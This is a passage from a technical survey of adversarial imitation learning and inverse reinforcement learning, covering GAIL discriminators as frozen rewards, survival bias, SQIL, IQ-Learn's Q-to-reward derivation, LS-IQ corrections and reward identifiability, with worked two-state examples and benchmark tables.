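In most environments, neither the expert nor the learner ever visits the great majority of state-action pairs. The ratio at these pairs is zero divided by zero, and D's value there does not affect the discriminator's loss. The network's output at such a pair depends on its initial weights, how it extrapolates from other pairs, and anything it retains from earlier rounds.

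Wang and colleagues describe the reward at an exact match as an indicator of the expert's support, meaning the set of pairs the expert ever visits. Such an indicator would be worth keeping because it would reward a new learner for staying where the expert had been. But the match fixes the reward's value only on the support, and nothing in the objective forces it to be zero elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also report from their earlier work that the adversarial reward can be unreliable where expert data are sparse and can lead the learner away from the intended behaviour.

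GAIL training tends to correct such errors. If the learner exploits a region with an undeservedly high reward, the next discriminator update includes the learner's pairs from that region and lowers D there. A frozen discriminator no longer gets these updates. A new learner trained on it also starts with random behaviour, which may be far from both the expert's recordings and the final learner's data.

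One remedy is to multiply the adversarial reward by a score that depends only on the expert's data. Wang and colleagues train one network to reproduce, on the expert's state-action pairs, the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error is low near those pairs and high elsewhere. A high error gives a low score, which removes most of the reward. The score can also be used alone as a fixed reward, without adversarial training, but it performed poorly when the demonstrations were sparse.

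Some recent work on humanoid robots replaces the discriminator with a different score. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) builds on a 2025 method that trains a diffusion model to remove noise from reference motions and then freezes it. The policy gets a higher reward when the frozen model removes noise more accurately from the policy's motion. Because the model learned only from the reference motions, it can still distinguish movements that resemble them from movements that don't after the policy imitates well.

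### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator trained on camera images may never output values close to 0.5, even when the learner performs the task well. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why. At first the discriminator can tell expert from learner either by their behaviour or by irrelevant details, such as brightness or the starting positions of objects. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, so the discriminator relies more on the details. The learner often cannot change these, so its reward becomes uninformative just as it begins to succeed.

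Żołna and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms that learned from images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Ordinary GAIL learned to lift a block but failed when other objects were in the scene. In another test, they changed the colour of the expert's gripper from light to dark, to imitate wear and scratches on a real robot, and this degraded a strengthened version of GAIL.

Their own method uses frames from the start of each episode, where differences between the expert and the learner are unlikely to reflect skill because neither has done much of the task. When the discriminator can separate these frames better than chance, the training loss pushes it to unlearn the distinction. The method matched the human demonstrators on all four main tasks. It requires knowing which data contain only irrelevant differences, which was easy here but may not be in general.

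They also end an episode early once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's running median for ten consecutive steps. Successful behaviour then rarely appears in the learner's data, so the discriminator keeps scoring the finished task as expert behaviour. In terms of the ratio, ρ_π stays small at the goal, so D stays high there. This deliberately prevents the learner's data from matching the expert's, which would reduce the reward to a constant.

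In *SeMAIL* (2023), the learner and expert controlled the same simulated running robot, but with different videos playing in the background. The discriminator gave the learner's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's when the learner's world model included the whole image, but a probability close to 0.5 when the model kept only the robot's body. A final output far from 0.5 is therefore not evidence of a usable reward, because the discriminator may be responding strongly to the background.

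Such details are harder to remove when the demonstrators are people. The pauses and different stopping times that Orsini and colleagues found in human recordings are part of the behaviour, so cropping the image would not remove them.

### When the reward formula does the work

The constant left by an exact match is harmless in the two-state world, where the episode never ends. Many tasks end, such as when a robot falls over or reaches its target, and the learner usually gets zero reward from then on. The formula that turns D into a reward then favours long or short episodes regardless of what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive, so every further step adds reward, an effect called survival bias. The other common formula, log D, is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly.

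Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task of three states, in which the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. If a learner goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing, the best discriminator sets D to 1/2 for the first step, 2/3 for the step into the goal and 0 for the step back, which gives rewards of 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice.

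In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) give a more general version. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for every expert action and zero for any other. A learner can then follow the expert almost to the goal and circle there, alternating between an expert action and a wrong one. Circling earns more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618, and practical discount factors are close to 1. If the penalty for each wrong action instead equals the reward for an expert action, circling is never better than finishing. This is the argument for using log-odds as the reward, since they can be positive or negative. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank adopted that formula for their GAIL runs.

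Both papers also report policies trained without demonstrations and with the discriminator held at 0.5, to check the formula alone. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 at the end of GAIL training, so these runs also show what re-optimising a policy on it would produce.

With a constant positive reward, Kostrikov and colleagues reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. That is roughly a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved. The episode ends when the robot falls, so this reward is enough to teach it to stay up. Jena and colleagues used five small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations from a trained agent. The figures are success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes each.

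| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), trained | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log(1 − D), D held at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D, trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, D held at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Log-odds, trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Empty, the episode ends only at the goal, and a constant penalty solves the task perfectly, so success there is not evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts, so a learner that only tries to end the episode quickly opens the nearest door and sometimes succeeds by chance. RedBlueDoors requires opening the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. The constant penalty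 never succeeds there, while the trained discriminator with the same formula succeeds 83% of the time, a difference due to the discriminator itself.

Any test of a frozen discriminator on tasks that end therefore needs a constant reward as a baseline. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly argue that if an agent can solve a task with a strictly positive reward, a good GAIL policy is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

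Their own remedy is to have the discriminator score the state after the episode ends, so that the reward for finishing is learned from the expert's demonstrations. With 600 human demonstrations on simulated robot-arm tasks, GAIL's positive formula failed completely without this change, while the corrected method learned quickly. Jena and colleagues object that a single end state cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one. In their version of the method, the success rate on GoToDoor was 0.26.

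Log-odds rewards have a weakness too. Early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner, so most of the learner's rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that learners often ended episodes early, which avoided further negative rewards.

### Re-optimisation on real discriminators

Ni and colleagues ran the re-optimisation test on several rewards, each learned from one expert trajectory. New policies trained on rewards from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reached between 79% and 96% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. Those trained on rewards from f-IRL, their own method for learning a fixed reward, reached between 82% and 102%. These results show that a frozen reward can pass this test when training fits it as a separate function.

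AIRL, whose discriminator includes a separate reward term, did far worse, with the new policy earning −3% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah. The original policy reached only 19% there, so the result may reflect a failed training run more than any problem with freezing the reward. Ni and colleagues did not test AIRL's rewards on the other three robots because its original policies had already failed on them. They also left out GAIL because they class it among the methods that recover no reward.

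Ni and colleagues did include GAIL's discriminator in another experiment, in which a point moves around a square room and the demonstrations cover the room evenly. They used each method's final signal as the potential Φ in a shaping term, to help a new learner find a distant goal. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a poor signal could slow the search but not change what counted as success. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning rose with distance from the starting corner, which encourages a learner to spread out. GAIL's discriminator had a different pattern that would not lead to even coverage.

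Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *RILe*, report a better result for AIRL. On a simulated humanoid, they froze AIRL's reward and used it to train new policies with random noise added to their actions. The new policies scored 5,005 with mild noise and 4,967 with strong noise, compared with 5,623 for the original policy without noise. Policies trained on rewards from RILe, which uses a second learner to set the rewards, scored about 5,200 at both noise levels. The two studies of AIRL used different robots and implementations, and AIRL's original policy worked well in one and badly in the other. *RILe* also gives no result for GAIL's discriminator.

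Albaba and colleagues measured how changes in GAIL's reward relate to changes in the learner's performance. On a simulated walking humanoid, the correlation was positive early in training, then turned negative and stayed negative. They suspect that the discriminator saturates and stops responding to small improvements. If so, its last updates poorly reflect the task, although a correlation measured during training doesn't show what would happen if the reward were re-optimised.

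None of these experiments trains a new policy on a frozen GAIL discriminator alone and reports its return. The closest practical use is in computer animation. *ASE* (2022) first trains a simulated character to perform many natural movements, using a discriminator to score how natural they are. It then freezes the discriminator and adds its output, as a style reward, to a separate task reward when training on new tasks. The earlier *AMP* (2021) trained the discriminator jointly with each policy.

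The ASE paper notes that in earlier work, policies trained against a fixed discriminator often behaved unnaturally because they exploited the discriminator's quirks. This problem largely disappeared in ASE, because the new policy could only choose among movements that an already trained lower-level controller could produce. That kept it close to behaviour that the discriminator had been trained to judge.

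## How inverse soft-Q learning replaces the reward with a Q-function

GAIL's discriminator has to change whenever the learner does, which makes training hard to stabilise. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) showed that a learner can imitate without a learned reward. Its algorithm, soft Q imitation learning, gives recorded expert transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's own transitions a reward of 0. It then runs soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning method that adjusts Q to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. Each training batch contains equal numbers of expert and learner transitions.

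Soft Q-learning can use another agent's transitions, so the rewards of 1 on the expert's transitions affect the learner before it has reached any of the expert's states. A high Q-value in a recorded state raises the Q-values of actions that lead there. A learner that strays from those states therefore has an incentive to return, which behavioural cloning doesn't provide.

The reward depends on who acted, so the same action in the same state has a reward of 1 in the expert's data and 0 in the learner's. Averaged over a balanced batch, the reward for a state-action pair is ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π), which is the output D of GAIL's optimal discriminator. Like D, this average flattens to 0.5 as the learner approaches the expert's behavior. Reddy and colleagues describe this as a decay of the reward for mimicking the expert, and found that it did no harm in practice if training stopped once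 the squared Bellman error reached its minimum.

In the two-state world, with an entropy weight of 1 and a perfect fit to these average rewards, SQIL's learner ends up heading for R with probability 0.53, compared with 0.622 for the expert. Part of the shortfall arises because rewards between 0 and 1 are small compared with an entropy bonus of that size.

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on four image-based games and three tasks with low-dimensional observations. SQIL beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL. In the car-racing test, the learner's car started at a right angle to the track, a position none of the recordings contained.

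### Writing the reward in terms of Q

The soft Bellman equation computes a Q-function from a reward, but it can also be rearranged to compute a reward from a Q-function:

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here V is still the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, prove that this correspondence is one-to-one when Q can be any table of numbers. Searching over Q-functions is then the same as searching over rewards, so they substitute r_Q into the inverse reinforcement learning problem, which chooses r to maximise

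E_expert[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) − ψ(r)

With r_Q in place of r, the inner maximum no longer needs a reinforcement learning run, because its solution is already known. Q is by construction the soft Q-function of r_Q, so the best policy is the softmax of Q, with log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). On each step, that policy's reward plus entropy term is, on average over next states,

r_Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

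In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, each −γV(s′) cancels the V(s) of the following step. Only the soft value of the starting state, V(s₀), remains. For the true reward in the two-state world, this is the average of 1.948 and 2.948, which is the total of 2.448 found earlier by adding reward and entropy. The whole problem becomes

maximise over Q: E_expert[r_Q] − E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q)

IQ-Learn maximises this expression by training one function, Q, which gives the policy through the softmax and the reward through r_Q. It uses no discriminator and, when the set of actions is finite, no separate policy network.

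The same cancellation shows why the regulariser ψ matters. V depends only on the state, so the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) also equals V(s₀) on average along the expert's trajectories. Without ψ, the objective reduces to E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π(a|s)], the log-likelihood of the expert's actions that behavioural cloning maximises. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this objective unchanged, so it does not distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. A penalty on r_Q selects among these rewards and makes the Q-values of successive states depend on one another.

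SQIL's loss is very close to this formula but omits the starting value V(s₀). Expanding its squared errors gives −2 E_expert[r_Q] plus penalties on r_Q² for both expert and agent data, so minimising it favours a high expert return under r_Q. Reddy and colleagues derived this relation themselves by comparing SQIL with a regularised form of behavioural cloning that includes V(s₀). They kept the simpler loss because it was easier to add to existing code and seemed to do better in an ablation on a lunar-landing game.

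### The chi-squared regulariser

Garg and colleagues use penalties that depend on the reward only at the expert's state-action pairs. The objective can then be written with a concave function φ:

J(Q) = E_expert[φ(r_Q)] − E[V(s₀)]

Different choices of φ correspond to different distances between the occupancy measures, as in GAIL. One choice gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the best reward for a given learner is then log(1 + ρ_expert/ρ_π) − log 2, which is GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), minus the constant log 2. The constant has no effect in a task that never ends, so GAIL and this version of IQ-Learn define the same ideal problem there and differ in how they solve it.

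Most of the experiments use a squared penalty, φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. For a fixed learner, the best reward at each pair maximises

ρ_expert (r − r²/(4α)) − ρ_π r

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_expert). The reward is positive where the learner visits a pair less often than the expert does, and negative where it visits more often. Substituting this reward back and summing over all pairs gives

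α Σ (ρ_expert − ρ_π)² / ρ_expert

The sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which is zero only when the two occupancy measures match. IQ-Learn therefore looks for the policy that minimises α times this divergence minus the policy's entropy. Written out in terms of Q, the objective is

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]] − E[V(s₀)] − (1/(4α)) E_expert[(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])²]

In the two-state world, take α = 1 and start with Q = 0 for all four pairs. Both soft values are then 0.693, the implicit reward is −0.347 everywhere, and the learner chooses at random. The gradient raises each Q-value according to how often the expert took that action. It also lowers Q-values through the soft values of the starting states and the next states. A step of size 1 gives these values:

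| After one gradient step | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | −0.083 | 0.169 | 0.205 | −0.118 |

Under the softmax policy from this table, the probability of heading for R is 0.563 in L and 0.580 in R. Repeating the update with small steps brings these probabilities to 0.589 and 0.588. They remain below the expert's 0.622 because the penalty limits the size of the reward the method can infer, while the entropy bonus keeps its full weight. With α = 10, the probability is 0.618 in both states. Garg and colleagues also note that the learned policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it.

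In a comparison on the lunar-landing game with one recorded trajectory, the chi-squared, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences performed about equally well, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence did worse.

### Where the objective is concave

Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q when Q is an unrestricted table and φ never decreases. The log-sum-exp V is convex in Q, so r_Q is concave in Q, and a non-decreasing concave function of r_Q is also concave. Because J is concave, every local maximum is a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes reaches the best solution.

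The chi-squared φ violates the second condition because it rises only up to r = 2α and then falls. J may therefore not be concave in Q where the implicit reward exceeds 2α. This matters little when Q is a full table, because the best reward, 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_expert), never exceeds 2α, so the solution lies outside the region where concavity can fail. The objective is also concave everywhere in r, and each r corresponds to exactly one Q, so J has no local maximum in Q that isn't global.

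This guarantee doesn't hold when the Q-function is a neural network. J may still be concave in the Q-values, but training changes the network's weights, and the Q-values depend nonlinearly on those weights. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) extend the method to teams in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*. Each agent has its own Q-function, and "mixing networks" combine the agents' soft values and implicit rewards into team totals. They prove that the objective keeps a single optimum in the agents' Q-values if the mixing networks are convex and non-decreasing, but the proof likewise doesn't cover the weights of the networks that produce those Q-values.

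With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution, so the method trains a separate policy network, the actor, to approximate the softmax. The objective is still concave in Q for a fixed actor, but Q maximises it while the best actor minimises it, which brings back part of the adversarial structure. Garg and colleagues argue that this is safer than GAIL's adversarial training because the actor always moves towards a known target, the softmax of the current Q. They claim convergence given enough steps, but their argument concerns ideal functions and doesn't cover two networks trained on samples.

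### Estimating the objective from data

A learning algorithm has only samples, so it must estimate the expectations in J. It always estimates the expert term from recorded transitions. It can estimate the starting value by averaging V over the recorded starting states, but Garg and colleagues found that Q then overfits those few states. They use the cancellation again to bring in more data. The discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) equals V(s₀) on average for any policy's trajectories, so transitions from the middle of an episode can also be used to estimate the starting value.

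| Quantity | Version | How IQ-Learn estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| E_expert[φ(r_Q)] | All | Recorded expert transitions |
| E[V(s₀)] | Online | V(s) − γV(s′), half from the learner's stored transitions and half from the expert's |
| E[V(s₀)] | Offline | V(s) − γV(s′), expert transitions only |
| V(s) | Discrete actions | Exact log-sum-exp of the Q-values |
| V(s) | Continuous actions (actor-critic) | Average of Q(s, a) − log π(a\|s) over actions drawn from the actor |

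The online version lets the learner act in the environment, which brings in states that the expert never visited. The offline version uses only the recordings. With the chi-squared penalty, it minimises

−E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/(4α)) E_expert[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss, and the second penalises the implicit reward on recorded transitions. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty that links each state to the next. When Garg and colleagues removed that link by setting the discount to zero, training on the pole-balancing task became unstable and the learner's returns decayed.

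A small task from the same paper shows the benefit of acting in the environment. The task has three states. The expert's single demonstration never visits one of them, but the learner ends up there by chance half the time. The right action in that state leads back to the expert's path. Behavioural cloning has no data for that state and scored 54 out of 100. SQIL and online IQ-Learn, which act in the environment, both scored 100.

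The squared penalty is biased when transitions are random. As Kang explains, a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, but not of the squared error. The average squared error is too large by the variance of γV(s′). In IQ-Learn, this penalizes actions with uncertain outcomes, even if the expert had good reason to take them. The effect doesn't appear in deterministic simulators, where most of the tests take place.

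### The results of 2021

Garg and colleagues compared the online version with GAIL and ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially. They used five simulated robot tasks, each with one demonstration from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. The scores are average returns.

| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
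| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The gap was largest on Humanoid. A random policy scores about 123 there, so GAIL had learned almost nothing, and ten demonstrations raised its score only to 372. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, however, GAIL matched the expert on a simulated humanoid. The 2021 comparison used a public library's version of GAIL and a different expert, so implementation and tuning may explain much of GAIL's failure. They don't affect IQ-Learn's near-expert score.

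On six Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn scored 19 against the expert's 21 on Pong and 320 against 376 on Breakout. It did worst relative to the expert on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295. Its normalised scores were three to seven times those of SQIL and similar methods, and GAIL played almost at random after a million steps. These were strong results in 2021, but every demonstrator was a trained network, so they aren't evidence of how well IQ-Learn learns from human recordings.

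### Instability and the LS-IQ repair

The robot results also depended on a change that the derivation doesn't include. In continuous control, Garg and colleagues penalised the implicit reward on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's, to stabilise the Q-values. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of this additional penalty in *LS-IQ*.

With the original penalty, the best reward is 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_expert), which falls without limit where the learner often goes and the expert almost never does. Q then has to fit extremely negative values. If the penalty has weight c and covers an equal mixture of expert and learner data, the best reward becomes

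r = (1/c) (ρ_expert − ρ_π) / (ρ_expert + ρ_π)

This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. For c = 1 it equals 2D − 1, where D is again the best discriminator's output. The method now minimises a bounded chi-squared divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and the mixture.

Completing the square in the new objective shows that training moves the implicit reward towards 1/c on expert transitions and towards −1/c on the learner's. The version of IQ-Learn that people ran on robots is therefore close to SQIL with rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The negative reward restores the learner's return, which SQIL leaves out of the objective.

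Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn wrongly sets the value of terminal states to zero. If every learner transition has a target reward of −1 and the discount is 0.99, staying in a terminal state forever should be worth −100 to the learner. A value of zero therefore makes falling over look much better than carrying on. Kostrikov and colleagues had described the same reward bias in GAIL, but in IQ-Learn it occurs without a discriminator. LS-IQ, the corrected algorithm, sets the terminal value to −1/(c(1 − γ)) in the learner's data and 1/(c(1 − γ)) in the expert's data. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, the learner often failed to reach the goal under the original rule but succeeded under the new one.

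LS-IQ makes two further changes to keep Q in range. It clips the learner's target values to the range of returns that the fixed rewards allow. For expert transitions, it replaces the usual target, which depends on the current estimate of the next state's value, with the maximum return, 1/(c(1 − γ)). Using this fixed target improved performance significantly in the ablations. Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that it has only an intuitive justification and biases the solution towards the expert's data. The target is also the same for every expert transition, whatever the expert achieved there.

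Their analysis also found a mismatch in the policy update. Once the penalty covers the learner's data, it depends on the policy, so the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly. They derived a correction that requires an additional network, but it made little difference in the experiments. The mismatch therefore seems to matter less in practice than how the method handles episode endings and targets.

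In the main comparison, all methods were reimplemented in one software framework and tested on six simulated robots, with 1 to 25 demonstrations and five training runs per setting. LS-IQ did as well as or better than GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. The original IQ-Learn code switches between two estimates of the starting value depending on the task, and this choice strongly affected the results. The estimate based on V(s) − γV(s′) performed badly on Hopper, Walker and Atlas (a full-size humanoid), which can all fall and end the episode early. It did better on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes almost always run to a fixed length. The other estimate treats every state the learner visits as a starting state, which lowers the value of bad states more strongly. IQ-Learn's high scores from 2021 therefore show what it can achieve with the right variant for each task.

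### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on the same formula. *RIZE* (2025), a method with adaptive regularisation, starts from IQ-Learn's squared penalty and its map from Q to reward. IQ-Learn also remains a standard baseline, though it no longer leads in every respect.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares IQ-Learn with eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen and two manipulation tasks. IQ-Learn needed between 6.9 and 14.9 hours per task. DRAIL, a descendant of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, needed between 1.7 and 7.5 hours and was faster on all six tasks. Removing the discriminator therefore did not make training fast. However, every method had the same budget of steps, so these times don't measure how long each one took to reach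 a given level of skill.

The study focused on recovered rewards, and IQ-Learn's had the second-lowest average agreement with the true reward among the nine methods. The study doesn't report how well IQ-Learn's own policies imitated the expert, and it cites LS-IQ without testing it. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor overturns the 2021 and 2023 imitation results.

Chen and colleagues' competing method also learns a Q-function before a reward, but in completely separate steps. It first trains a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to copy the expert. This policy gives the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. For a softmax expert, Q also rises fastest in this direction. The method fits Q to these directions, computes V from Q, and only then fits a separate reward network. The whole process, including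 diffusion training, took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task.

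## Reading a reward back from a learned Q-function

IQ-Learn stores no reward, but its Q-function yields one by subtraction. For a step that takes action a in state s and ends in state s′, Garg and colleagues compute

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of the action and everything that follows it, and γV(s′) is the value of what follows, so the difference is the reward for the step itself. In the two-state world, the Q-function for the true reward assigns 0.974 to staying in L. The soft value of L is 1.948, so the reward for that step is 0.974 − 0.5 × 1.948 = 0. For staying in R, the reward is 2.474 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 1.

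The formula needs the next state, which has to come from the environment or a model of it. When transitions are random, the reward computed from a single next state can differ from r(s, a), and only the average over next states equals it. If a step ends in a better state than expected, the formula subtracts a larger V(s′) and returns a lower reward. R's soft value is 1 higher than L's, so a step that ends in R would get a reward 0.5 lower than the same step ending in L.

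With continuous actions, V also depends on the actor network. Garg and colleagues prove that the actor's estimate of V is lower than the exact log-sum-exp by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actor and the softmax of Q. If the actor has not yet converged to that softmax, V is too low and the reward too high, even if Q is correct.

### One reward per Q-function, many Q-functions per policy

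Garg and colleagues prove that each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. Cao and colleagues prove that infinitely many rewards produce the same policy (see the first section). These results are compatible because different Q-functions can produce the same policy, and the recordings show only the policy.

The expert's action probabilities fix the differences between Q-values within a state. In the two-state world, the action that leads to R must have a Q-value 0.5 higher than the other. Adding 10 to both Q-values in L preserves that difference, so the softmax policy stays the same, but the rewards change. The formula now gives 5 for staying in L, 10 for moving from L to R, 1 for staying in R and −4 for moving from R to L. This is potential shaping with Φ(L) = 10 and Φ(R) = 0.

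The one-to-one result therefore means that the reward is fixed once training has settled on a Q-function. The data alone don't determine which Q-function that is, so it must also depend on something else, such as a penalty, the starting values of the network or an assumption about the task.

### The log-probability of an action as a reward

Subtracting V(s) from both Q-values in each state gives another valid Q-function for the same expert. By the softmax rule, this new Q-function is log π(a|s). Its soft value is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0 in every state. The formula therefore subtracts zero, and the reward is log π(a|s), which is −0.474 for heading for R and −0.974 for heading for L.

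This calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the soft value is zero under any dynamics. Every next state therefore has the same value, and a soft-optimal learner with this reward repeats the expert's action probabilities. This is why the log-policy row in the first section passed the re-optimisation test, even though it contains no information beyond the policy.

The same is true of a large part of every reward that comes from a Q-function. Since Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), the formula becomes

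r(s, a, s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

The first term depends only on the policy, and the other two are potential shaping with V as the potential. A claim that IQ-Learn has recovered more than a policy is therefore a claim about V, which the expert's action probabilities do not determine.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for tasks of finite length, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning over log-probability rewards is equivalent to behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood, even with a finite set of recordings. For other classes of rewards, the equivalence with a maximum-likelihood fit over the corresponding soft-optimal policies holds on average. With a finite sample, it requires deterministic dynamics, because random transitions add a term V(s′) − E[V(s′)] at each step. This term vanishes for log-probability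 rewards because V is zero. The same randomness distorts a reward read from a single transition.

Inverse reinforcement learning can still add information by restricting the possible rewards, for example to weighted sums of known features. For such rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. They scale this error by direction, ignoring any direction in which changing the weights does not affect the loss. More trajectories therefore improve only the parts of the reward that behaviour can identify.

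Some methods use a log-probability reward on purpose. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) first clones the expert and then defines the reward as

τ (log q(a|s) − log p(a|s))

Here q is the cloned policy, p is a prior policy such as uniform random choice, and τ weights the penalty for departing from the prior. The paper calls this reward coherent because the cloned policy is optimal for it. It also shows that the reward is a shaped version of the expert's own reward, with the soft value as the potential. Training can then start from the cloned policy and continue in the environment.

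*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts this method to fine-tune large pretrained policies. It describes the reward as a dense signal that encourages the agent to follow the demonstrations and to return to them after straying. The strength of the incentive to return depends on the penalty. At the full weight τ, the soft value is again zero everywhere, so returning gains nothing. With a weaker penalty, states where the clone differs clearly from the prior become more valuable than states where it has learned nothing, so a learner gains by returning to them. Any improvement on the clone then comes from training in the environment, since the reward was computed from the clone alone.

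### What the chi-squared penalty selects

IQ-Learn chooses among the possible rewards through its penalty. As the previous section derived, the chi-squared version ends training with the reward

r = 2α(1 − ρ_learner/ρ_expert)

This measures how far the learner still differs from the expert. Both occupancy measures sum to 1, so the expert's average reward is always zero, however well the expert performed. The table gives the solution in the two-state world for three penalty strengths, with an entropy weight of 1.

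| Penalty | Learner heads for R | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.589 in L, 0.588 in R | −0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| α = 10 | 0.618 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| Vanishing (α → ∞) | 0.622 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.622 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reward does not fade to zero as imitation improves, because the factor 2α grows as fast as the mismatch shrinks. At α = 10 the learner stays in L only 1.7% more often than the expert, but with 2α = 20 the reward for staying is still −0.35.

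Apart from the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective equals the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which all rewards in the expert's family maximise equally. The penalty in the last IQ-Learn row is too weak to move the learner away from that maximum, so its only effect is to select the reward in the family with the smallest mean square under the expert's data.

That mean square is 0.047, compared with 0.246 for the true reward even after we subtract the constant that minimizes it. Spreading reward out in small amounts lowers a quadratic penalty, so minimizing the penalty moves part of the reward for being in R onto the actions that lead there. The result depends on actions, although the true reward does not. It also scores leaving L above leaving R, even though the true rewards for those steps are 0 and 1, respectively. A learner trained on this table reproduces the expert exactly, but a person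 who inspected the table would get the wrong idea of what the expert values.

The selection also depends on how often the expert visited each pair. If all four pairs are weighted equally, the table with the smallest mean square is −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. The gradient updates in the first section produced this same table, starting from a table of zeros.

The values in the vanishing-penalty row are also in GAIL's discriminator, but a small entropy weight shrank them almost to zero there. IQ-Learn returns them at full size when the entropy weight is 1. However, Garg and colleagues mostly used weights of about 0.01, and for a given expert policy, all the rewards in the family shrink in proportion to the weight. A new learner trained on the reward has to use the same entropy weight.

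The penalty doesn't apply where the expert has no data, so the reward has no lower limit at state-action pairs that only the learner visits. In a neural network, how negative the reward becomes at these pairs depends on when training stopped and how the network generalises. The additional penalty on the learner's transitions, described in the previous section, removes this problem, but the reward at pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits is still extrapolated.

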